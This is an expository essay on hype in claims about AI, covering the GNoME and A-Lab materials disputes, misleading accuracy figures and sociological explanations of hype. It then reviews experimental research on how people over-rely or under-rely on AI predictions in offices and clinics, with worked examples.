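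According to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, critics have called for the retraction of the GNoME paper because many of its supposedly new crystals are duplicates. IUCr notes that near-duplicates also appear in databases of crystals that people have made and measured, so not every duplicate comes from AI.

#### The robot laboratory

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* alongside DeepMind's paper. It described A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix and heat powders and software determines whether the product is the intended one. They reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets, or 43 with some human help.

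The software identified each product from how it scattered X-rays. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered crystals that A-Lab was trying to make. They argued that anyone claiming a new material must also rule out known ones, because a good match between the X-ray pattern and the target is weak evidence if a known compound would match equally well. They still called the robots' ability to run the whole process impressive.

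Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led A-Lab, replied in Nature that researchers usually count a disordered version of a predicted crystal as a success. In 2026 Szymanski and colleagues published a correction. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials". They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and analysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive.

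A-Lab's researchers gave up the claim that made the news but kept most of the claim that their robots work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests wording that the evidence supports: A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and test target compounds, and only independent checks can show whether any of them are new. The correction took more than two years and was possible only because outsiders could examine A-Lab's X-ray data.

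### "91% accurate"

News coverage can mislead readers with a correctly calculated number. In 2018, Wang and Kosinski, of Stanford, reported that a model could distinguish gay men from straight men in photographs with 91% accuracy. Newsweek told its readers that AI could now work out from a picture of their face whether they were gay.

In Scientific American's *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus*, Eric Siegel, a former computer science professor, explains that the 91% was an AUC. The model correctly identified the gay man in 91% of pairs of one gay man and one straight man, but in ordinary use nobody supplies such pairs.

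The study gives a base rate of 70 gay men in every 1,000. Siegel says that if the model's users set it to find two thirds of the gay men, more than half of the men it flags will be straight. He is right if the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Out of 1,000 men, the model would then flag 47 gay men and 66 straight men, so 59% of its flags would be wrong. It would classify 910 men correctly, which happens to be 91%, but a program that called every man straight would get 930 right.

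Siegel also describes a variation in which researchers report the accuracy they would get if both groups were the same size. Under the same assumptions, this model would score 83%. That is lower than 91% but still misleading, because with the same setting and the real base rate, almost three quarters of the men it flagged would be straight.

Siegel found the same confusion in coverage of models said to predict psychosis, criminality and bestselling books. He was collecting bad examples, so his list doesn't show how common the mistake is. He blames the researchers more than the journalists, because the researchers used the word "accuracy" in the paper's abstract and a reporter would have needed to know some statistics to catch the error.

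### What firms and buyers gain

Firms have a financial incentive to make strong claims. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a "novelty trap" in which investors expect quick returns, so developers exaggerate how fast and original their work is and play down doubts about safety and reliability. Private investment in AI was about 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the ImageNet photograph test to advertise a better result.

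Being labelled an AI company may help a start-up raise money. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI mattered to the product. Start-ups with the label raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other software companies. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't prove that the label alone brought in the extra money. Nor do they prove that founders lied, because outside databases had applied many of the labels.

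Some products go well beyond the research behind them. In *Machine learning without critical thinking only encourages tech pseudoscience*, Glover describes a company that markets face classifiers for types such as "High IQ", "Bingo Player" and "Terrorist". In studies meant to support such products, he argues, researchers who assume that faces reveal character and then search photographs for correlations will probably find some. The next study can cite those correlations as evidence that the link exists.

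Buyers can also gain from a strong claim. The manager who bought the benefits office's overpayment model has to justify the price, and "90% accurate" looks better in a budget request than an AUC of 0.63. If the model fails, she can say that she relied on the supplier's figures. Suppliers who know this have little reason to volunteer the AUC, and one who does may lose the contract to a rival who reports only the accuracy. Regulators can penalise suppliers for false claims about AI, but it is harder to punish them for a true figure that most buyers misread.

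### Three explanations from sociology

Individual incentives don't fully explain why people keep believing claims that others have criticised. Sociologists have proposed at least three explanations, which predict different things.

#### Promises that bind

*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argues that promises help to create the technologies they describe. A promise attracts money, staff and partners to something that does not work yet. Once funders have paid, they expect results, and the people who made the promise can't easily withdraw it without losing support. On this account, claims will be strongest early on, when there is little evidence, and the people who made them will be slow to withdraw them.

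The materials dispute fits this account fairly well. DeepMind made its largest claims on the day of publication and stood by them months later, and the clearest concession about GNoME came from a researcher who had left the company. But a researcher who was confident and correct would also stand by his claims. The account explains how promises attract support but is little help in predicting which ones will come true. Rosenblatt's 1958 promise of speech translation, which eventually came true, attracted attention and money in much the same way as promises that failed.

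#### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how doubt about a technology varies with distance from it. The engineers who made the measurements knew how many assumptions went into them and had doubts, as did people who were committed to a rival technology or hostile to the whole enterprise. Managers and users in between, who belonged to the programme but did not produce the evidence, were the most confident. MacKenzie called this dip in doubt at middle distance the certainty trough.

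If the same is true of machine learning, the manager who bought the overpayment model should be more confident in it than either its developer or a claimants' lawyer. Some evidence from climate modeling goes against this. In *Seductive Simulations?*, Myanna Lahsen (2005) drew on years of fieldwork among climate scientists and found that people who built climate models were not always the best judges of the models' faults. Some became attached to models they had spent years on, and some outside scientists who worked with weather observations were more critical.

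GNoME is also hard to reconcile with MacKenzie's theory, because the people who built it made the strongest claims. The experimental chemists who doubted those claims do fit the theory's description of people committed to another method. Machine-learning developers may differ from missile engineers because they can build a model without knowing much about what it predicts, such as crystals or benefits claims.

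#### Enchanted determinism

Campolo and Crawford call their explanation "enchanted determinism". People describe deep learning as magical, because nobody can fully explain how it works, and also as an accurate instrument that reveals facts about a person. Campolo and Crawford argue that this combination protects the makers, who can cite a system's accuracy as the reason to use it and its mystery as an excuse when it does harm. Unlike most accounts of hype, theirs applies mainly to systems that succeed, at least by their makers' measures.

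One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. After it made a strange and effective move against Lee Sedol, a Wired reporter wrote that machines were capable of "moments of genius". The head of DeepMind later compared the way a successor, AlphaZero, played chess to an alien's. Campolo and Crawford object that such programs perform mathematical optimisation on a very large scale. They are right, but the word "superhuman" is still accurate, because the programs play better than any person.

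The photograph study is a better example. Wang and Kosinski could not say exactly what their model had detected, but suggested that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret. They also wrote that their findings were consistent with a disputed theory about hormones before birth. They thus used a high score in place of evidence about causes. The photographs came from a dating site, where people choose how to present themselves, so the model may have picked up differences in grooming or camera angle.

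Campolo and Crawford's explanation, that talk of magic shields companies from responsibility, works less well for models that aren't mysterious. Epic's sepsis model and Google Flu Trends both used simple, well-understood formulas, yet people trusted both too much. Commercial secrecy about the details protected their makers. Campolo and Crawford also interpret only a few cases, and don't measure whether talk of magic makes anyone less likely to hold a company responsible.

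### Does the word "AI" change what people believe?

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested part of this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. They gave people word puzzles and told them in some rounds that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them. There was no AI, and the difficulty never changed. People expected to do better when they thought an AI was helping, and afterwards they still believed it had helped.

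Less favourable publicity might not prevent this. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024) told some people that an AI would make them worse at a task with letters on a screen, though again there was no AI. Participants expected to do well with the AI whichever description they had read. These tasks are small and low-stakes, but they suggest that people start with high expectations that a sentence of warning does little to change.

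Shoppers can react in the opposite way. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed people product descriptions that were the same except for the term "artificial intelligence". The term made people less willing to buy, especially risky products such as medical devices. The two sets of results are compatible, because a person may well believe that AI is powerful and still not want it in charge of their health. None of these experiments measured whether people believed a forecast more than its track record justified.

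*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides the best evidence on magic in particular. People who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at what it could do, though they did not rate its abilities more highly than other people did. This gives Campolo and Crawford's idea some support outside the universities and technology companies they wrote about. It also suggests that explaining how a model works could reduce unwarranted enthusiasm, but could also put some people off a useful tool.

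### Critics who exaggerate

Critics of a technology can spread hype by accepting its makers' claims and then condemning the consequences. The historian Lee Vinsel (2021) calls this "criti-hype". Someone who warns that cameras will soon expose every gay person in a crowd is assuming that Newsweek interpreted the 91% correctly. Wang and Kosinski defended their study as a warning of this kind, saying that governments and companies seemed to be using such classifiers already.

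Opponents of hype make some of the same mistakes as its producers. Campolo and Crawford write that a model could identify men's sexuality from one image 81% of the time, but that figure comes from comparing pairs of images. Kapoor and Narayanan say that political scientists claimed to predict civil wars with "accuracy" of well over 90%, and explain only in a footnote that "accuracy" here means AUC.

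Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that critics had "quickly debunked" the materials claims, and quoted a verdict that most of A-Lab's products were misidentified and the rest were already known. The claim about misidentification has held up less well than the claim that the rest were known, because the 2026 correction confirmed 36 of the 40 identifications. The correction comes from A-Lab's own team, but reviewers checked the new analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan called GNoME's list "mostly junk" based on the 250 compounds that Cheetham and Seshadri had examined. According to 404 Media, Cheetham and Seshadri themselves thought the underlying approach was sound.

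A critic can also be out of date. Thais wrote in 2024 that only a handful of prototype self-driving vehicles had been tested on public roads, and that safe ones would not arrive soon. Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020. Thais was right that executives had promised such cars too early, but their broken promises were poor evidence of what the cars could do by 2024.

Experts' forecasts have also been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The problems were new, so the systems could not have seen the answers in training. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still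 substantially underestimating progress in AI. Progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that a model can forecast overpayments, but a benefits office that dismissed every new system because of past hype would sometimes reject one that had become better at this than its clerks.

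## Do people rely on machine predictions more than they should?

Experiments have found that people sometimes rely on machine predictions too much and sometimes too little. Students and pilots have followed automated advice that their own instruments contradicted, and people paid for accuracy have abandoned a model after seeing it outperform them. Which error people make depends on the task and on what they have seen the machine do. The findings also depend on how researchers count errors, because some common measures count a sensible decision as a mistake.

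### Measuring reliance

In most experiments, participants first answer a question alone, then see the advice, and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

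weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. An algorithm estimates 163, and she changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the algorithm's, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.45. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

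The best weight to give an algorithm's advice depends on how accurate the person and the algorithm are. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, each answer should get a weight in inverse proportion to its average squared error. If the algorithm's typical miss is half the size of the person's, its squared error is a quarter as large, and the best weight is 0.8. Different behavior can produce the same average weight in an experiment. The average is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway to the advice, but also if half the participants adopt it and the other half ignore it.

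For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often report the switch fraction. They take the decisions in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's and calculate how often she switched to the AI's answer. This measures how much she relied on the AI, but not whether she was right to. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt correct AI advice when their own first answer was wrong.
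- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI is wrong.

Suppose the clerk in the benefits office and an AI each give a yes-or-no answer on the same 100 claims, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right at first | 58 | 12 |
| Clerk wrong at first | 22 | 8 |

The clerk is right on 70 claims and the AI on 80. They disagree on 34. After seeing the AI's answers, the clerk switches in 18 of the 22 claims where only the AI is right, so her relative AI reliance is 82%. She keeps her own answer in 3 of the 12 where only she is right, so her relative self-reliance is 25%. She switches in 27 of the 34 disagreements overall, so her switch fraction is 79%.

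Her final score is 58 + 18 + 3 = 79. The advice improved her score by nine, but she would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time. If she had known who was right in every disagreement, she would have scored 92.

An older method counts every wrong answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance. By that method, the clerk over-relied on 17 of the AI's 20 errors, including eight she had made herself before seeing any advice. The newer rates exclude those eight, so she over-relied on 9 of the remaining 12. Two laboratories could therefore report over-reliance of 85% and 75% for the same person. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments that used each method.

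Both methods also require a correct answer to compare with, and the newer one requires the person's first answer. In practice, a clerk usually sees the score before forming an opinion, and having to answer first may make her more careful or more stubborn. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that measures like these often fail to show when an AI is useful to doctors.

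### Following a prediction that turns out to be wrong

The clerk switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on nine claims. Researchers using either method would count all nine as over-reliance. But if nothing in the files distinguished those claims from the others where she and the AI disagreed, switching was reasonable, because the AI is right in 22 of every 34 disagreements.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual definition can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same results. The clerk scored lower than the AI alone, which suggests she should have followed it more, but 9 of her 13 avoidable errors came from following it, which suggests she should have followed it less.

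They solve this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The ideal decision-maker sees the file and both answers, knows how often each adviser is right in cases of that kind, and picks the answer with the better expected result. The clerk over-relies on the AI if she chooses its answer in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker does, and under-relies on it if she chooses it in a smaller share.

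Whether the clerk relies on the AI too much therefore depends on what information the files contain. Suppose 10 of the 34 disputed claims include a letter from the applicant's employer, and the clerk is right in eight of those 10, while the AI is right in 20 of the other 24. Her best policy is then to keep her own answer when there is a letter and follow the AI when there isn't. The table compares this situation with two extremes.

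| What the file reveals about who is right | Disputes in which it is best to follow the AI | Best expected score | Verdict on following it in 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 of 34 | 80 | Under-reliance |
| Something, through the employer's letter | 24 of 34 | 86 | Over-reliance |
| Everything | 22 of 34 | 92 | Over-reliance |

Guo and colleagues also separate two reasons for a poor result. In the example with the letters, the clerk scores 79, but the best expected score is 86. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI in 27 disputes would follow it in all 24 without a letter and in 3 with one, for an expected score of 84.2. So the clerk loses 1.8 points by following the AI too often, which they call reliance loss, and 5.2 points by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Warning her to be more sceptical would address the smaller loss. To make experiments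 comparable, they divide both losses by the gap between the best score and the score of the better adviser alone, here 86 − 80 = 6.

This method doesn't penalise people for bad luck, and it weighs errors by their consequences. If the clerk and the AI were equally likely to be right about a claim, it would make no difference whether she followed her own judgement or the AI's. But the method compares her with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each is right, with and without a letter. A clerk in her first month hasn't had time to learn those rates, and that may be the only reason she falls short of the ideal.

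### Automation bias in the cockpit and the clinic

The evidence for over-reliance is clearest when people have better information in front of them and don't use it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and the aid was usually right.

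Sometimes the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. At other times the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about two thirds of the time. Psychologists call missing an unannounced event an omission error and following a wrong recommendation a commission error.

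In a simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), professional pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. This is a reasonable precaution if there is a real chance of fire, but the pilots had said beforehand that they would want more evidence than a warning message.

A mammogram is harder to read than a gauge, so radiologists have less certain evidence to check the advice against. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

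| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The correct suggestions came first, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the system, and it is reasonable for a newcomer to defer to a tool that has been right every time. The very experienced radiologists had more reason to notice a problem, since they could detect many of the errors. The study doesn't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work, where a system's errors are usually rarer and not deliberate.

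### Aversion and appreciation

Other researchers have found people rejecting good predictions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to use admissions records to forecast how well business students had done, or to forecast how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. People's forecasts about the students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's.

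Some participants first watched the model make forecasts and saw the correct answers. Others watched a person, or both, or neither. All then chose whether to be paid according to the model's next forecasts or a person's. In some versions of the experiment, that person was the participant. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model after it made errors, but were more forgiving of a person who made larger ones.

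*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds. The researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 0.45 of the way from their first guess to the estimate when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of how songs would do in the charts.

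The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants didn't see the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform also tended to choose it. People may therefore begin with a favourable view of algorithms and abandon it too quickly after seeing errors. Logg and her co-authors also found that people preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment rather than another person's.

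People can also prefer algorithms to human advisers without relying on them too much. Participants relied on the algorithm more than they relied on other people, but still too little. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so nearly everyone would have been more accurate if they had fully adopted the algorithm's estimate. In another experiment, national-security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm's advice less than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

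#### When each occurs

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human when they believe that the AI is more capable and that the task doesn't require attention to a person's individual circumstances; otherwise, they prefer the human.

The pooled results fit this rule. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, and otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. These differences are moderate compared with how much answers vary from person to person, which is what a standard deviation measures. If the answers follow bell curves, a random person judging an AI would be more favourable than a random person judging a human about 58% of the time when both conditions hold and 36% of the time otherwise.

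The rule predicts what people will prefer, which may differ from what would serve them best. A benefits claimant may feel that only a human can understand her circumstances, but an office that tests both might find the model more accurate for people like her. The meta-analysis also found that people favored AI more in what they said than in what they did, and that aversion to AI was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The second finding fits the evidence that people who know less about AI are keener to use it.

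Errors can also reduce reliance outside the laboratory. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that advised clinicians during ordinary visits to 16 clinics in Kenya. A minority of its responses didn't fit the case or local practice. Clinicians said these responses made them lose confidence in the tool, and they ignored many recommendations that would have helped patients. This looks like the reaction that Dietvorst and his co-authors found, though some of the neglect may have come from lack of time, since a busy clinician may reasonably stop reading the messages if she has to read every one to find those that are useful.

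### Doctors who received wrong advice

Language models make the problem harder because they explain their answers fluently whether or not they are right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, describes a test of this effect on 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

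Three graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted difference in those cases was about 28 points. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses would have fallen from about 90% to about 62%, so the physicians still got most of these cases right, perhaps partly because some never looked at the bad advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

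Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong advice harms reasoning. If so, the trial shows that bad advice is dangerous, but not that people are especially inclined to believe machines. To show that, the researchers would have needed a third group that received the same errors from a human colleague.

An earlier experiment made a similar comparison, and its results support the objection. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, but told some of them that the advice came from an AI. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever source the researchers named, even though the radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI.

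A wrong diagnosis caused by bad advice from software still harms the patient, even if a colleague could have misled the doctor too. Doctors may also get far more advice from software than from colleagues, and one faulty system can mislead many of them at once. But if doctors have trouble recognising bad advice from anyone, teaching them to be suspicious of AI in particular won't help much.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better to ignore a system that made errors in half its cases. Its results don't apply directly to a real system, which might make fewer errors or less convincing ones.

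#### Comparing the harm with the benefit

Two other experiments allow a comparison with decisions made without advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and the researchers scored their choices against those of experts. Without a recommendation, the clinicians' average accuracy was 35.7%. Correct recommendations raised it to 38.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while incorrect ones lowered it to 29.9%.

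If those averages are right, a wrong recommendation lowers accuracy about twice as much as a correct one raises it. The system would have to be right more than 68% of the time to help these clinicians. A system that was right 60% of the time would be much more accurate than the clinicians if it chose alone, but its recommendations would make their choices slightly worse.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with 50 general practitioners, found larger effects in both directions. The doctors diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing what they thought was an AI's opinion. When the opinion was right, correct diagnoses of everyday cases rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, and the doctors became more confident in their decisions. The two effects aren't strictly comparable because the wrong opinions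 came with different cases. The rise in confidence is still a bad sign, because a doctor who becomes surer of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared consultations that used a chatbot called PreA with consultations that didn't. The researchers could tell the two sets of doctors' notes apart only about as well as by guessing, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They interpret this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors ignored the chatbot, or if it suggested what they would have done anyway. Comparing notes also can't establish what the doctors would have done with a wrong suggestion.

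### The physicians who didn't notice that the labels were wrong

In the experiments so far, a participant could have caught an error by examining the case more closely. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from outcomes that a system was wrong. They recruited 223 physicians through an online survey platform, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. They asked the physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, both invented for the study.

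Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, she rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The drug actually had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, the chance was 70% with or without the drug.

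| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. Without it, a patient's chance of recovery was 20% instead of 70%, so a typical physician lost between six and seven recoveries in that group and fewer than two in the other. It was sensible to withhold the drug from some patients, because that was the only way to learn what happens without it, but this did not justify withholding it mainly from one group.

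In the second experiment, the physicians also concluded that a useless drug worked. Vinas and her co-authors call this an illusion of causality. People tend to see a causal link when they often give a treatment and patients often recover, even if just as many would have recovered without it.

The physicians' decisions produced some of the misleading evidence. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the other. A physician who compared these two rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, she had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. In the second experiment, the overall recovery rates were equal, but an average physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug and about 8 of the others.

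This may also explain why these physicians behaved so differently from Dietvorst's participants, who gave up on a model after seeing it err. Those participants could compare each forecast with the correct answer, but the physicians could not tell from any single patient that the labels were wrong, because even a "highly sensitive" patient might not recover. The clerk has the same difficulty with a score of 0.82, which she can check only by counting outcomes over many claims.

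Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and hospitals train them to follow established classification systems unless there is a strong reason not to. They probably assumed that somebody had validated this one. These are good reasons for deferring at first, but weaker reasons for deferring in the final ratings, because the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by the time the researchers asked them how well the drug had worked.

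Telling participants that the labels came from an AI may not have mattered much. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users in an experiment that didn't explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither a favourable attitude to AI nor a belief that this AI was reliable predicted how often a physician gave the drug. Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or labels from a human expert, so it is hard to say how much the supposed use of AI contributed to the pattern.

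### Do people and AI do better together?

The best-known attempt to combine such results is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

In a meta-analysis, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. The clerk in the worked example, for instance, scored 70 alone and 79 with the AI, which would have scored 80 without her. Vinas and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone, which is the opposite of its average result.

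The average covers very different situations. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. The combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options, although few of the experiments involved creative tasks.

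When a team scores below the AI alone, the score doesn't show which error caused the loss. People who ignored half of the AI's good advice and people who accepted all of its bad advice could both score below the AI. In Guo's framework, the problem might be how much people relied on the AI or which cases they relied on it for.

The experiments in the meta-analysis also predate today's models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a newer system, a large language model, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. Fifty physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Those with access to the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only ordinary references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored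 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

The physicians with the model therefore gained almost nothing from it, even though it was considerably better than they were at this task. Some may have rejected correct advice, but others may not have known how to get good advice from it. The researchers wrote the prompts when the model worked alone, while the physicians had to write their own. The gap is thus partly a failure to use the tool well rather than a decision to reject its answers.

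According to Medical Economics, physicians writing in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, say that supervision by doctors could make care worse, and that an AI alone tends to outperform a human-AI team wherever it is consistently better than humans alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors found a similar pattern, and improvements in AI since 2023 have probably extended it to more tasks.

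But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the doctors. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. An AI that gives the best diagnosis from such a summary might do worse if it also had to gather the facts, such as whether the patient had stopped taking her pills. A hospital may also want a doctor to remain responsible for the decision, even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate on average.

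In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, usually online workers. Seven experiments used a simulated AI. About half of the researchers acknowledged that the tasks had little to do with the participants' expertise. Someone who earns a small fee for classifying birds has less reason to check the AI's advice than a clerk whose mistake could leave a family without money, but also less pressure to finish quickly, so it isn't obvious which of them would rely on the AI more.

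Researchers have also measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the same 22 experiments, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and 8 a measure of under-reliance. A reader who counts published findings could conclude that over-reliance is more common merely because more experiments have measured it.

### What people say about AI

Many people who say they distrust AI use it anyway, so surveys of trust may not show where over-reliance is likely. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly. Among employees who used it at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI.

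Americans are also wary of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But their answers depended heavily on the task. About three quarters thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 70% said the same about looking for fraud in benefits claims. Most wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love or in advising people about their faith. These answers roughly fit the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis, since people regard love and faith as more personal than the weather.

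Results from patients are similar but less reliable. Bionews (2025), a company that runs news sites and online communities for people with rare diseases, reported that most of the patients it surveyed were sceptical of health information from AI. The company asked again in early 2026, and 617 people answered its main question about trust. It announced the result under the title *Rare Disease Patients Are Adopting AI Faster Than They Are Trusting It* (2026). The respondents came from the company's own communities, so they may not represent other patients, let alone the general public.

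Someone might rely on a system she doesn't trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also use AI to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risks or explore what it can do. An employee with 40 documents to summarise by Friday may use a chatbot she considers mediocre because she can't read them all. Some people have no choice, like a clerk whose office makes her refer every claim that scores above 0.8. For a patient whose disease most doctors have never seen, a doubtful answer tonight may be better than waiting four months for a specialist.

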